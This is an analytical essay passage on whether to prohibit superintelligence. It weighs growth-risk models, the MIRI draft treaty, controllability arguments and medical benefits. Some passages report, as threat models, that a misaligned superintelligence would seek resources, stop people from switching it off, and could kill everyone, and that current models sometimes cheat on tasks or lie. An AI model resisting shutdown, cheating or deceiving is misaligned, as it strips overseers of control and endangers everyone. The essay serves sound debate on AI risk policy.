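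Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time the world spends there. Suppose that at one stage people can easily engineer pathogens but cannot yet detect outbreaks early or make vaccines quickly, and that the hazard during this stage is 0.2% a year. If the world takes 20 years to get through it, the total risk is about 4%. If it takes 10, the risk is about 2%. Stopping halfway is the worst choice, because the hazard then continues forever. They add that going backwards would not help. If the world returned to its 1924 condition, the hazard might be much lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

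This argument assumes that safer technology lies ahead. To explain why it might, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. The hazard becomes *δ* = *δ̄* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*, where *δ̄* is a constant, *A* is the level of technology and also the most people could consume, and *x* is the share of that amount they do consume. The rest goes to safety, for example through bans on risky production methods or spending on pandemic detection. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how strongly the hazard responds to *A* and *x*. The model requires *β* to be larger than *α*, so a society that holds its consumption steady and spends all further growth on safety becomes safer over time.

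While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As they get richer, they become less willing to risk their lives for more consumption, as in Jones's model. The planner then gives up a growing share of consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. The hazard falls fast enough to give civilization any chance of lasting indefinitely only if *γ*, the measure of risk aversion that Jones also uses, is above 1.

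In their example, *γ* is 1.5 and technology grows by 2% a year, which is close to the growth rich countries have had without superintelligence, so the example resembles a world under a ban. The hazard is 0.1% a year today and rises until about 2050. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. If a superintelligence could end all the other dangers at once, and the only alternative were never to launch it, humanity should accept a launch risk of up to 35%. But a ten-year delay would add only about 1.1% of background risk, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced launch risk by a little more than a percentage point.

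Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe the growth rate that minimizes risk as "typically positive and may easily be high". Commentators have taken this as an argument against slowing AI. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) claims that freezing progress while danger exists "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe", and Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." These conclusions go well beyond the paper. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it leads to severe regulation sooner.

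A prohibition on superintelligence would let other research continue, so the proof that stagnation leads to catastrophe applies only to a much broader ban. Critics can still argue that superintelligence would speed up every kind of research, and that giving it up would slow technology as a whole. Even so, the proof holds only under certain conditions, several of which are doubtful in the case of superintelligence.

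One condition for this result is that the acceleration speeds up every technology equally. In a counterexample from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks on a fixed schedule, as 1/(1 + *t*)². If technology grows more slowly than 1 + *t*, total risk is finite and humanity may survive. If it grows faster, total risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Supporters of a ban fear something similar with superintelligence, because computers could improve AI capabilities faster than people can advance laws, treaties and some of the safety research.

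The danger must also come mainly from having technologies rather than from developing them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an exponent, *ζ*, to measure how steeply the yearly hazard from development rises with the pace of invention. Doubling the pace halves the time needed to develop the same technologies, so total risk stays the same if *ζ* is 1 and doubles if *ζ* is 2. Good policy makes speed less dangerous, because people take more precautions when invention is faster. But if all the risk came from development, the safest course would be to stop. The December 2025 version of their paper, which 2PM quotes, adds state risk, the risk from having technologies. The growth rate that minimizes risk may then be modest, but "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

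The risk of launching a superintelligence is mostly a transition risk, so the paper supports the critics' claim that humanity shouldn't stand still forever, but it provides little support for taking this step before researchers have made it safer.

The argument also depends on governments buying more safety as they grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge evidence from Shulman and Thornley that current policy is far from optimal, even for governments that care little about the distant future. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, one commenter objects that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and will do so however rich they become. According to Faster, Please!, Aschenbrenner similarly warns in his essay *Situational Awareness* that an international race through an intelligence explosion would create extreme risks.

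### Whether advanced AI would add to the danger

Binder's model assumes that a successful launch ends all other dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, disputes this even for a superintelligence that obeys its operators perfectly. He worries about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap instructions that a small group with an ordinary education could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. But researchers once made mousepox far deadlier by accident, and later work made it lethal even to vaccinated mice. In the 1980s and 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo looked for weapons that could kill nearly everyone. Nielsen thinks science will probably discover recipes for ruin eventually, and that superintelligence would greatly speed this up. An obedient system could do enormous harm if it served a cult like Aum Shinrikyo,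 so solving the control problem would not remove this danger.

Rapid technological progress could also leave too little time for good decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, including new weapons of mass destruction. In the paper's example, if the events of the past century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. An aligned superintelligence could advise on such decisions, but some of the new dangers would arrive before it did. The paper argues that people should prepare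 for such rapid progress, but does not claim it would be worse than slower progress.

If AI just below superintelligence makes it easier to build weapons, *μ* rises as AI improves, and a ban that allows everything short of superintelligence could leave the world waiting at its most dangerous point. If *μ* rose from 0.1% to 1% a year there, the best launch risk would rise from about 0.9% to about 9%, and critics would have a much stronger case for moving on to superintelligence. A supporter of a ban could answer that AI development should stop earlier, before *μ* rises, but that would give up more benefits.

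### Defences that do not wait for superintelligence

Engineered pandemics account for much of the danger in Ord's estimates, and many defences against them are already familiar, such as monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, developing vaccines faster, and improving masks and indoor air. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down science as a whole. Bostrom recommended such a policy in his 2014 book on superintelligence. He called it differential technological development, which means delaying dangerous technologies and accelerating protective ones. Superintelligence could belong in either group, depending on how likely it is to be aligned.

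Nuclear war is harder to address with technology alone. Governments have known for decades that cutting arsenals and improving communication in a crisis would reduce the danger, and they often choose not to do so. A superintelligence might help them verify treaties or foresee the consequences of their decisions, as Bostrom hopes. But if one nuclear power were about to obtain it first, that might threaten the balance between them, and a rival might prefer to attack while it still could.

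Unknown technologies are the critics' best example, since nobody can prepare a specific defence against a weapon nobody has imagined. Yet Nielsen suggests that some recipes for ruin may be so hard to defend against that the only protection is never to develop the science behind them. A superintelligence could help by recognizing such science early and warning people away from it. People would then have to agree not to pursue it and enforce that agreement everywhere, as they would with a ban on superintelligence.

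## The case for prohibition, and its answer on lost benefits

The models so far take launch risk as an input. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this risk is close to 100% for any superintelligence built with present methods. Yudkowsky co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is the best-known case for an international halt. If they are right, prohibition would forgo almost none of the benefits the critics list, because a launch would almost certainly deliver none of them.

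### Why they expect a launch to kill everyone

Training an AI system adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the system's output scores well, and nobody can read the resulting goals off the weights or set them by hand. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI report that turns the book's demand into a draft treaty, starts from this point. A system that did well in training might have goals that only happened to coincide with what its trainers wanted. Yudkowsky often compares this with evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who use contraception.

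The next step in the argument is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire energy and materials, and to stop people from switching it off or building a rival. A system far more capable than its makers would succeed. It might kill people to remove them as obstacles, or as a side effect of whatever it was building. Scher and colleagues point out that, despite developers' efforts, users can still trick today's leading models into producing forbidden output, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie. They infer that developers are not on course to solve the much harder problems that will appear only in systems too powerful to correct.

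These failures show that training is unreliable. The claim that an error in a superintelligence's goals would almost certainly be fatal also requires that slightly wrong goals lead to much the same outcome as badly wrong ones. Many experts who take the danger seriously put the risk far lower. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Bengio's estimate that year was 20%.

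### "Now or never" and the sick

Yudkowsky addresses the lost benefits in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an answer to a reader's question on the website for his book with Soares. He spent several years trying to hasten AI before he concluded that alignment would not come automatically. He and Soares still want what their critics want, and would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. They argue that people could take the time to do the job properly, instead of either gambling now or losing the benefits forever.

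Critics reply that people will die during the wait. Yudkowsky agrees that delay would cost lives if the alternative were a safe superintelligence. But he writes that the one companies would launch "kills exactly the same people", and everyone healthy as well. He thinks sick people have better odds if the world stops trying to build superintelligence. Research on gene therapy and cancer vaccines can continue without it, and narrow AI can speed that research up. For those who would die too soon, he recommends brain preservation, which means storing the brain after death in the hope that later medicine could revive the person. He adds that nobody has asked the dying, or the families who would share the risk, whether they want to take it.

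This answer relies heavily on brain preservation because it is the only one of these routes that offers anything to people whom medicine can't save this year. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and only a few hundred people have had their brains or bodies stored. But if launching superintelligence means near-certain death, even a very small chance of revival is better.

### What the draft treaty would allow

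The MIRI draft treaty would stop AI development well short of superintelligence, because nobody can tell in advance how much training would produce a dangerous system. The US and China would lead the treaty, and a new technical body would run it. Developers could use up to 10²² arithmetic operations in a training run without oversight. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only approved methods. Training above 10²⁴ would be illegal unless the technical body granted an exemption, for instance for medical technology or self-driving cars.

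Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing AI systems in data centres that inspectors monitor. The draft also encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling. But its limit on training compute is a tenth of the threshold that defines "advanced" AI in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the draft's limit. People would therefore lose the benefits of most new general-purpose models as well as those of superintelligence.

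The treaty would also ban research on more efficient AI chips and on better ways to train general-purpose systems. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary here because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for ten years, a developer could get the same result with about one 59,000th of the operations, and a limit on training alone would be useless. Under the ban, narrow AI for medicine would have to run on chips that had stopped improving. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, tells British readers that they need not sacrifice growth. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would forgo useful capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

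### How long it would last, and how a country could leave

Article XV gives the agreement "unlimited duration", and no article states a condition that would end it. The draft is still meant as a conditional prohibition. Its preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the treaty as a way to gain time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds. In the accompanying report, Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the restrictions might be justified if there were a field of alignment research with years of success behind it, expert consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They expect this to take "potentially decades". They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

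Legally, the ban would end only if the treaty's Executive Council amended it by consensus. The council would at first consist of the US and China, so either could keep the ban in force even after the other was satisfied that the danger had passed. A review conference would meet every three years but could not lift the ban.

Treaties commonly lack criteria for ending them once they have achieved their purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined eight agreements on arms control and the environment and found such criteria in none of them. Finke warns that an AI agreement without them might outlast the risk, and recommends a five-year term, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties could then accept those conditions, extend the term by two years, or let the agreement end.

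A country could withdraw from the MIRI treaty with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its equipment for making advanced chips and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025). If it then worked towards superintelligence, the remaining members could still respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes. *Article XV* of the book's own version of the treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, has almost identical terms.

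### Smarter people first

According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares both believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at its current level of ability. They would rather end the wait by enhancing human intelligence, for example by uploading (running a copy of a person's mind on a computer), and letting the smarter people work out alignment. Other proposed methods of enhancement include choosing or editing embryos for genes associated with intelligence.

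Enhancing people is attractive because they would start with human motives, whereas an AI's motives come from training. Enhanced people might also be better at noticing that a proposed solution was wrong. Under this proposal, a ban would delay superintelligence for a long time but not rule it out, which answers critics who fear that later generations would never get the benefits.

Human enhancement offers much less to people alive now. If parents selected an embryo next year, the child would turn 25 in the early 2050s. At the present rate, about 1.5 billion people would have died by then. Uploading might be quicker or might never work, since nobody has done it. Smarter people might also build a dangerous superintelligence sooner than ordinary people would, so the plan depends on the treaty holding while they grow up. The MIRI draft does not list enhancement among the conditions for lifting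 the ban.

### Those who would never lift it

Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, asks governments to "permanently ban the development of smarter-than-human AI". Fortune (2026) distinguished it from Pause AI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in 2023 and which wants a halt until such systems are safe and under democratic control.

Stop AI's written proposal gives extinction and mass job loss as reasons for prohibition, and adds that human thought should always keep its leading place. Making superintelligence obedient would not answer the last two objections, so no amount of safety research could satisfy the group. But Yudkowsky's answer on lost benefits, that superintelligence would kill the sick instead of saving them, does not apply to a safe superintelligence. Anyone who would still forbid it has to argue that the ban is worth the lives a safe superintelligence would have saved.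 Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement, avoids the problem by denying that a ban would give up such benefits. Hardin reports that Moore wants powerful tools that cure diseases and considers superintelligence "completely unnecessary".

Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. He justified the ban by saying that company leaders admit they are losing control of their technology. This argument supports a ban that lasts until they regain control.

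The strongest argument for a permanent ban is that nobody could ever control a superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), a survey of arguments from several fields, concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy and the lawyer Tam Hunt explained the reasoning in the magazine Nautilus in 2023. They argue that to control a superintelligence, people would need to explain its choices, predict them, and verify that the explanations and predictions were right. But nobody can explain the decisions of even present systems, and only someone as intelligent as a superintelligence could predict exactly what it would do. Without reliable explanations or predictions to verify, people could reach at most probabilistic confidence, which Hunt and Yampolskiy consider unacceptable when everyone's life is at stake.

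Others have drawn stronger conclusions from this work. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* treats the control problem as unsolvable and efforts to make superintelligence safe as part of the danger. The introduction to *Don't Build Gods*, The Great Simplification's interview with Yampolskiy, calls safe general superintelligence "a mathematical impossibility".

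The argument does not establish that much. A spectator can predict that a chess program will win without foreseeing its moves, and a mathematician can check a proof that she could never have found. Whether people could check a superintelligence this way depends on whether they can define "safe" precisely enough. Uncertainty also doesn't imply high risk. Nobody can prove that an airliner will never crash, but people board it because crashes are rare. If researchers reduced launch risk to 0.1%, Hunt and Yampolskiy's standard would still forbid a launch, whereas Binder's model would have recommended one much earlier under most published estimates of other dangers. thezvi also doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, but sees "big costs to not building it" and so wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

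Supporters of a permanent ban may only need to show that the risk from launching superintelligence will stay at a few per cent, which is far easier to believe than that it will stay near 100%. In the earlier calculation where the world's other dangers shrink by 2% a year, never launching gives humanity the best chance of survival if safety research can't get launch risk below about 3%. But that calculation leaves out deaths from disease.

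Hunt and Yampolskiy end their article by asking for a pause, which is odd because if the control problem has no solution, there is nothing to wait for. They say there is no hurry, and that they would have backed OpenAI if it had stopped building stronger models and put all its computing power into aligning limited ones.

The idea of giving up such technology for good is older than the present industry. In a 2000 essay for Wired, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed "relinquishment", which meant no longer pursuing some kinds of knowledge in robotics, genetics and nanotechnology because the results could copy themselves and get out of control. He accepted that these fields might cure most diseases and greatly lengthen life, but still thought the danger too great. Depending on how governments applied it, Joy's plan might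 have restricted some of the genetic research that Yudkowsky now recommends to sick people.

*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) cites Joy's essay as a call to outlaw research that could lead to superintelligence, and objects that a ban would drive the work into private laboratories that nobody monitors. The MIRI draft's partial answer, which was not available to Joy, is that frontier training now needs thousands of specialized chips that a handful of companies make and governments could track.

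### What remains at a 10% or 20% risk

Yudkowsky's point about the same people dying settles the question of benefits only when the launch risk is close to 100%. At 95% risk, a launch gives a dying patient a 5% chance of survival, and ordinary medicine or brain preservation might do better. At 10% risk, a launch that brought immediate cures would give the patient a 90% chance, which brain preservation almost certainly can't match.

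"Now or never" is a false choice at any level of risk, but a critic can still ask how long to wait. If launching now carried a 10% risk of killing everyone, it would kill 800 million people on average. Each year of delay would lose at most 60 million lives, the number of people who die each year from all causes. Even a delay that removed the whole risk would therefore save lives on balance only if it lasted less than about 13 years. The table repeats this calculation for other levels of risk and for a superintelligence that would prevent only half of all deaths.

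| Launch risk now | Expected deaths from launching now | Longest worthwhile delay, if all deaths are preventable | Longest worthwhile delay, if half are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million | 7 years | 13 years |
| 10% | 800 million | 13 years | 27 years |
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 27 years | 53 years |
| 50% | 4 billion | 67 years | over 100 years |

If waiting removed only half of the risk, the delays would be about half as long. The sums are in lives rather than years of life, and they include only people who already exist. There are reasons to doubt that everyone would get the cures, though critics might object that the last column is too pessimistic about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that, on present trends, one to ten people would control an aligned superintelligence, so whether it ended most disease would depend on what those people wanted.

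By this calculation, a halt of a decade or so is defensible at a 10% risk, and one of 25 years at 20%, if people use the time well. The halt of several decades that MIRI has in mind is harder to justify at 10%. A permanent prohibition is not justified even at 50%, because everyone alive today would eventually die under it, whereas a launch would give them an even chance of escaping death. Its supporters have to reject some part of the calculation, for instance by giving weight to future generations or by denying that superintelligence could prevent death from old age.

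Scher and colleagues do argue for a long halt if the chance of extinction is 10%, a risk they call unacceptable and inconsistent with how governments treat other hazards. Nuclear regulators, for example, demand strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. But nuclear precautions can themselves cause deaths, as Germany's exit from nuclear power suggests, and regulators rarely have to weigh an industry's risks against a possible end to most disease. The comparison shows that 10% is far too much to accept for an ordinary gain, but critics deny that the gain is ordinary.

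### Irreversibility and the lack of a second attempt

A better reason for a halt is that a launch can't be undone. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that, when one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, keeping the other choice open is worth more than a simple comparison of average outcomes suggests. Suppose the 20% launch risk exists because researchers don't know whether their methods have a fatal flaw, and ten years of study would tell them. If they wait and launch only if they find the methods sound, they avoid the risk entirely, even though the study doesn't make the methods any safer.

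Critics can answer that the deaths during those ten years are also irreversible. That is true for each person who dies, but humanity could still launch afterwards. The argument from irreversibility supports delay but counts against a permanent ban, which gives up the option to launch later and makes any further information useless. It supports delay only while people are still learning something.

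The other reason is that nobody could learn from a failed launch. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by learning from its failures. SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed three times before it reached orbit in 2008, and the company used each failure to correct the next attempt. A misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody to make corrections. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this point in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, where he writes that humanity was lucky with nuclear weapons and that the chance to avoid engineering its own extinction "will not be offered to us a second time" (Browne, 2026).

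This is a reason to distrust the 10% figure. An airline's accident rate comes from millions of flights, but a launch risk of 10% is a judgment about something that has never happened, and first attempts at difficult engineering often fail. The judgment could also be too high. Developers survive and correct the failures of weaker systems, and optimists expect those lessons to carry over. But Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only once a system can overpower the people correcting it, when practice on weaker systems would no longer help.

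## How many of the benefits need superintelligence

Ban supporters also argue that people could still have most of the benefits while they waited. In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), the physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that most people want AI tools they can control, such as ones that cure cancer or prevent traffic accidents. Critics answer that curing ageing, or all disease, requires far more capable AI. If controllable tools could prevent half of all deaths, only the other half would count against waiting in the earlier calculations on delay, and the longest worthwhile delay at a 10% launch risk would rise from about 13 years to about 27.

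The chapter *Engineering the future* in *Keep The Future Human*, by Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre, gives the fullest account of the alternative. Aguirre would forbid only systems that combine autonomy, generality and very high capability. He would allow AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any person but does nothing else, and general systems that answer questions without acting on their own. Systems with two of the three properties would need careful management. This "Tool AI" category is much wider than narrow AI and includes some of today's general models.

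Aguirre expects humanity to lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there, because AI tools would make millions of human researchers more productive. He concedes that immortality and the cure for all diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". He adds that if some great benefit turned out to need superintelligence, people could build it once they knew how to do so safely, and "almost everyone" would still enjoy the benefit. That is true if the wait is short, but about 1.5 billion people would die in 25 years, and a permanent prohibition would rule out building it later.

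Some critics doubt that any such line can separate the benefits from the danger. Medicine depends on the rest of the economy. MRI scanners, for example, need superconducting magnets and liquid helium, which medical research alone would not have supplied. AI agents that could do almost any job would speed up all the industries medicine relies on, so these critics expect them to help patients far more than a better model of proteins would. But the ability to act competently in every field also makes such agents dangerous.

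### What specialized AI has done for medicine

AlphaFold is the supporters' best example. Google DeepMind built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Every two years since 1994, scientists have held a contest to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2, revealed in 2020, had a median score of 92.4 out of 100. According to the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog by American academics, it passed the level that the contest treats as equal to an experiment. By 2022, DeepMind had published predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science.

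Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it. But the shape doesn't show whether acting on that protein will help a patient, and many drugs fail because acting on their target doesn't help.

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, goes further towards answering that. The disease scars the lungs, and existing drugs can slow it but not reverse it. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the company used one AI program to choose a target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design a molecule that blocks it. No one had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç, tarihte ilk kez onay öncesi* reports that Insilico finished early discovery in 18 months and had to test only 78 molecules.

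The drug's Phase IIa trial enrolled 71 patients in China. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that after 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Some of that difference may be luck, because each of the four groups had only about 18 people. The Phase III trial will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase III if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030.

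Insilico Medicine also reports that rentosertib lowered patients' biological age on six "ageing clocks", which are statistical estimates of how old a body is. This is the most interesting claim about the drug for critics who care most about ageing, but it comes from the company that is developing it. Nobody yet knows whether drugs that lower these estimates help people live longer.

### What general models have done

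Not all of the recent results came from specialized programs. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude, its general-purpose model, had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a research group in Copenhagen then said that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

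Neither case settles how many of the benefits narrow AI could deliver. The dispute over the enzymes is about how much the model added to what the Copenhagen group already knew. The mathematical results are easier to judge because a computer can confirm a proof. But mathematics is also the field where a good idea needs the least physical testing. A proof is finished once someone has checked it, while a drug at the same stage still needs years of tests.

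### A ten-year drug programme with instant discovery

The table gives a simple example of how much those years matter. DonanımHaber reports that getting a molecule ready for human testing usually takes four to five years, and Xu estimates that the last stage takes three to four. The table uses the lower end of both ranges and illustrative figures for the other stages, for a total of ten years.

| Stage | Years today | If discovery is instant | If discovery is instant and later stages take half as long |
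|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety tests in the laboratory and in animals | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Phase I: safety in a few people | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Phase II: first signs that it works | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Phase III and approval | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Total | 10 | 7.5 | 3.75 |

Perfect discovery would shorten drug development by a quarter. Discovery accounts for an even smaller share of rentosertib's timeline. Insilico announced the candidate molecule in early 2021 after 18 months of discovery, so the remaining stages will have taken more than eight years even if regulators approve the drug in 2029.

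These totals measure how long each drug takes, not how many drugs arrive. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, and there were enough patients and laboratories to test them, ten times as many drugs could reach pharmacies each year after an initial 7.5-year wait. AI could also raise the success rate. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If only eight in ten failed, the same trials would yield twice as many drugs, even if each trial took just as long.

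Ageing is harder because researchers would probably have to learn from one treatment before designing the next. Suppose a cure took five rounds, each waiting for the results of the last. At today's pace that would take 50 years. Instant discovery would cut this to about 38 years, and also halving the length of the later stages would cut it to about 19. Critics who want to end ageing within the lifetimes of people now middle-aged therefore need an AI that speeds up much more of the process than discovery.

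### The delays that cleverness does not remove

Emilia Javorsky, a physician-scientist at the Future of Life Institute, argues in *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that hopes for superintelligence are misplaced because the complexity of biology, poor data and bad incentives hold back cancer medicine more than a lack of intelligence does. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, she says she went back to the medical literature and found survival almost unchanged since her father died of cancer over a decade ago. Overall cancer death rates have fallen, but some of that is due to less smoking and earlier detection. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees with parts of her essay, but in *F Cancer* he shares its objection to "technosolutionism" and notes that AI has not yet changed the outlook for cancer patients.

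The delays Javorsky describes are real, although she works for an organization that campaigns against superintelligence and would be expected to reach this conclusion. A trial that measures the yearly loss of lung function has to last about a year, however good the drug is. Recruiting patients also takes time. Rentosertib's 320 patients are spread over 47 centres, about seven per centre, and each centre needs its own staff, contracts and ethical approval.

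Once a cure exists, it still has to reach the sick. Drugs that cure tuberculosis have existed since the 1950s, but the disease still kills more than a million people a year. At the end of 2021, a year after the first COVID vaccines were approved, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Manufacturers had developed the vaccines by then, but doses were scarce and rich countries had bought them up.

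Many of these obstacles come from rules and budgets that governments could change now. Simplifying trial approvals and funding more trial centres would help patients without any new AI. Supporters of a ban can fairly say that anyone who wants faster cures should start there. Opponents of a ban can reply that governments have had decades to do this and mostly haven't.

### Whether superintelligence could shorten the rest

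Critics dispute that clinical trials must stay slow. Amodei, who expects AI to compress decades of medical progress into a few years, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. The biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo calls this view common but flawed in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, arguing that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress.

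Amodei's reasoning about the length of trials is sound as far as it goes. Suppose researchers enrol 2,000 older people, of whom 2% would normally die each year, and give half of them an anti-ageing drug. If the drug cut deaths by a fifth, the researchers would need to observe about 630 deaths to have a good chance of detecting the effect, which would take 17 years at roughly 36 deaths a year. If the drug halved deaths, about 65 deaths would be enough, and the trial would take just over two years, about an eighth as long.

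Even so, two years is still a delay, and rare or slow side effects might take longer to appear. A superintelligence might predict a drug's effects so well that regulators would accept its forecasts in place of some trials. But regulators would first need a record of correct forecasts, so the trials would have to continue for a while. The system might also run thousands of robotic laboratories at once and design factories that people could build faster. Critics of prohibition have a stronger case here than on discovery alone, because only a very general system could do all of this. Their claim is still a forecast, since nobody has built such a system, and no present system has shortened a Phase III trial by anything like that much.

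### A breakthrough without superintelligence makes waiting cheaper

If narrow AI or ordinary medicine greatly reduced deaths, people could reasonably wait much longer for a safe superintelligence. Bostrom examines this in his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In his main models, waiting is harmful mostly because people already alive keep dying. He assumes that one person in 40 dies each year before a launch, which matches an average of 40 years left to live. He also assumes that a successful launch reduces this to one in 1,400, about the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries.

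He writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, postponing a launch for 50 years would expose them to about as much risk of death as waiting less than ten years does now. Five years at today's risk plus 45 years at a tenth of it equals 9.5 years at today's risk. This applies even before the breakthrough happens, because people who foresee it already expect to live longer.

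Smaller advances help too. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, which doesn't discount the future, the formula for the best launch date implies that people should stop waiting when launch risk falls to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a launch, and *r* is the rate of safety progress, as in Binder's model. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, *p*\* is about 19%, and people should wait about nine years. If medicine first halved the death rate to one in 80, *p*\* would be 10% and the best wait about 15 years. Slow trials after the launch make much less difference. If the cures took ten years to reach people, *p*\* would barely move, because each year of waiting would still put off the cures by a year.

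Bostrom also tests the effect in a more detailed model, in which a superintelligence is ready to launch and researchers can study it directly. Their work reduces launch risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The table gives the best length of a pause before launch. All columns except the last discount later years of life by 3% a year.

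| Launch risk at the start | Death rate as today | Death rate doubles | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400, discounting at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 3 months | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 7 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
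| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

At a starting risk of 20%, even nearly eliminating death doesn't change the best pause, because the fast safety gains end after 1.3 years and the discount rate makes people impatient. At a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, which lowers launch risk from 26% to about 20%. The pauses in the last column are longer partly because it uses a lower discount rate, so the column overstates the effect of the medical breakthrough.

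All the pauses in the table eventually end. Bostrom thinks that even if people stopped dying, it could still be best to launch superintelligence eventually, provided life afterwards would be much better and safety kept improving. A breakthrough of this kind would therefore support a long conditional prohibition better than a permanent one.

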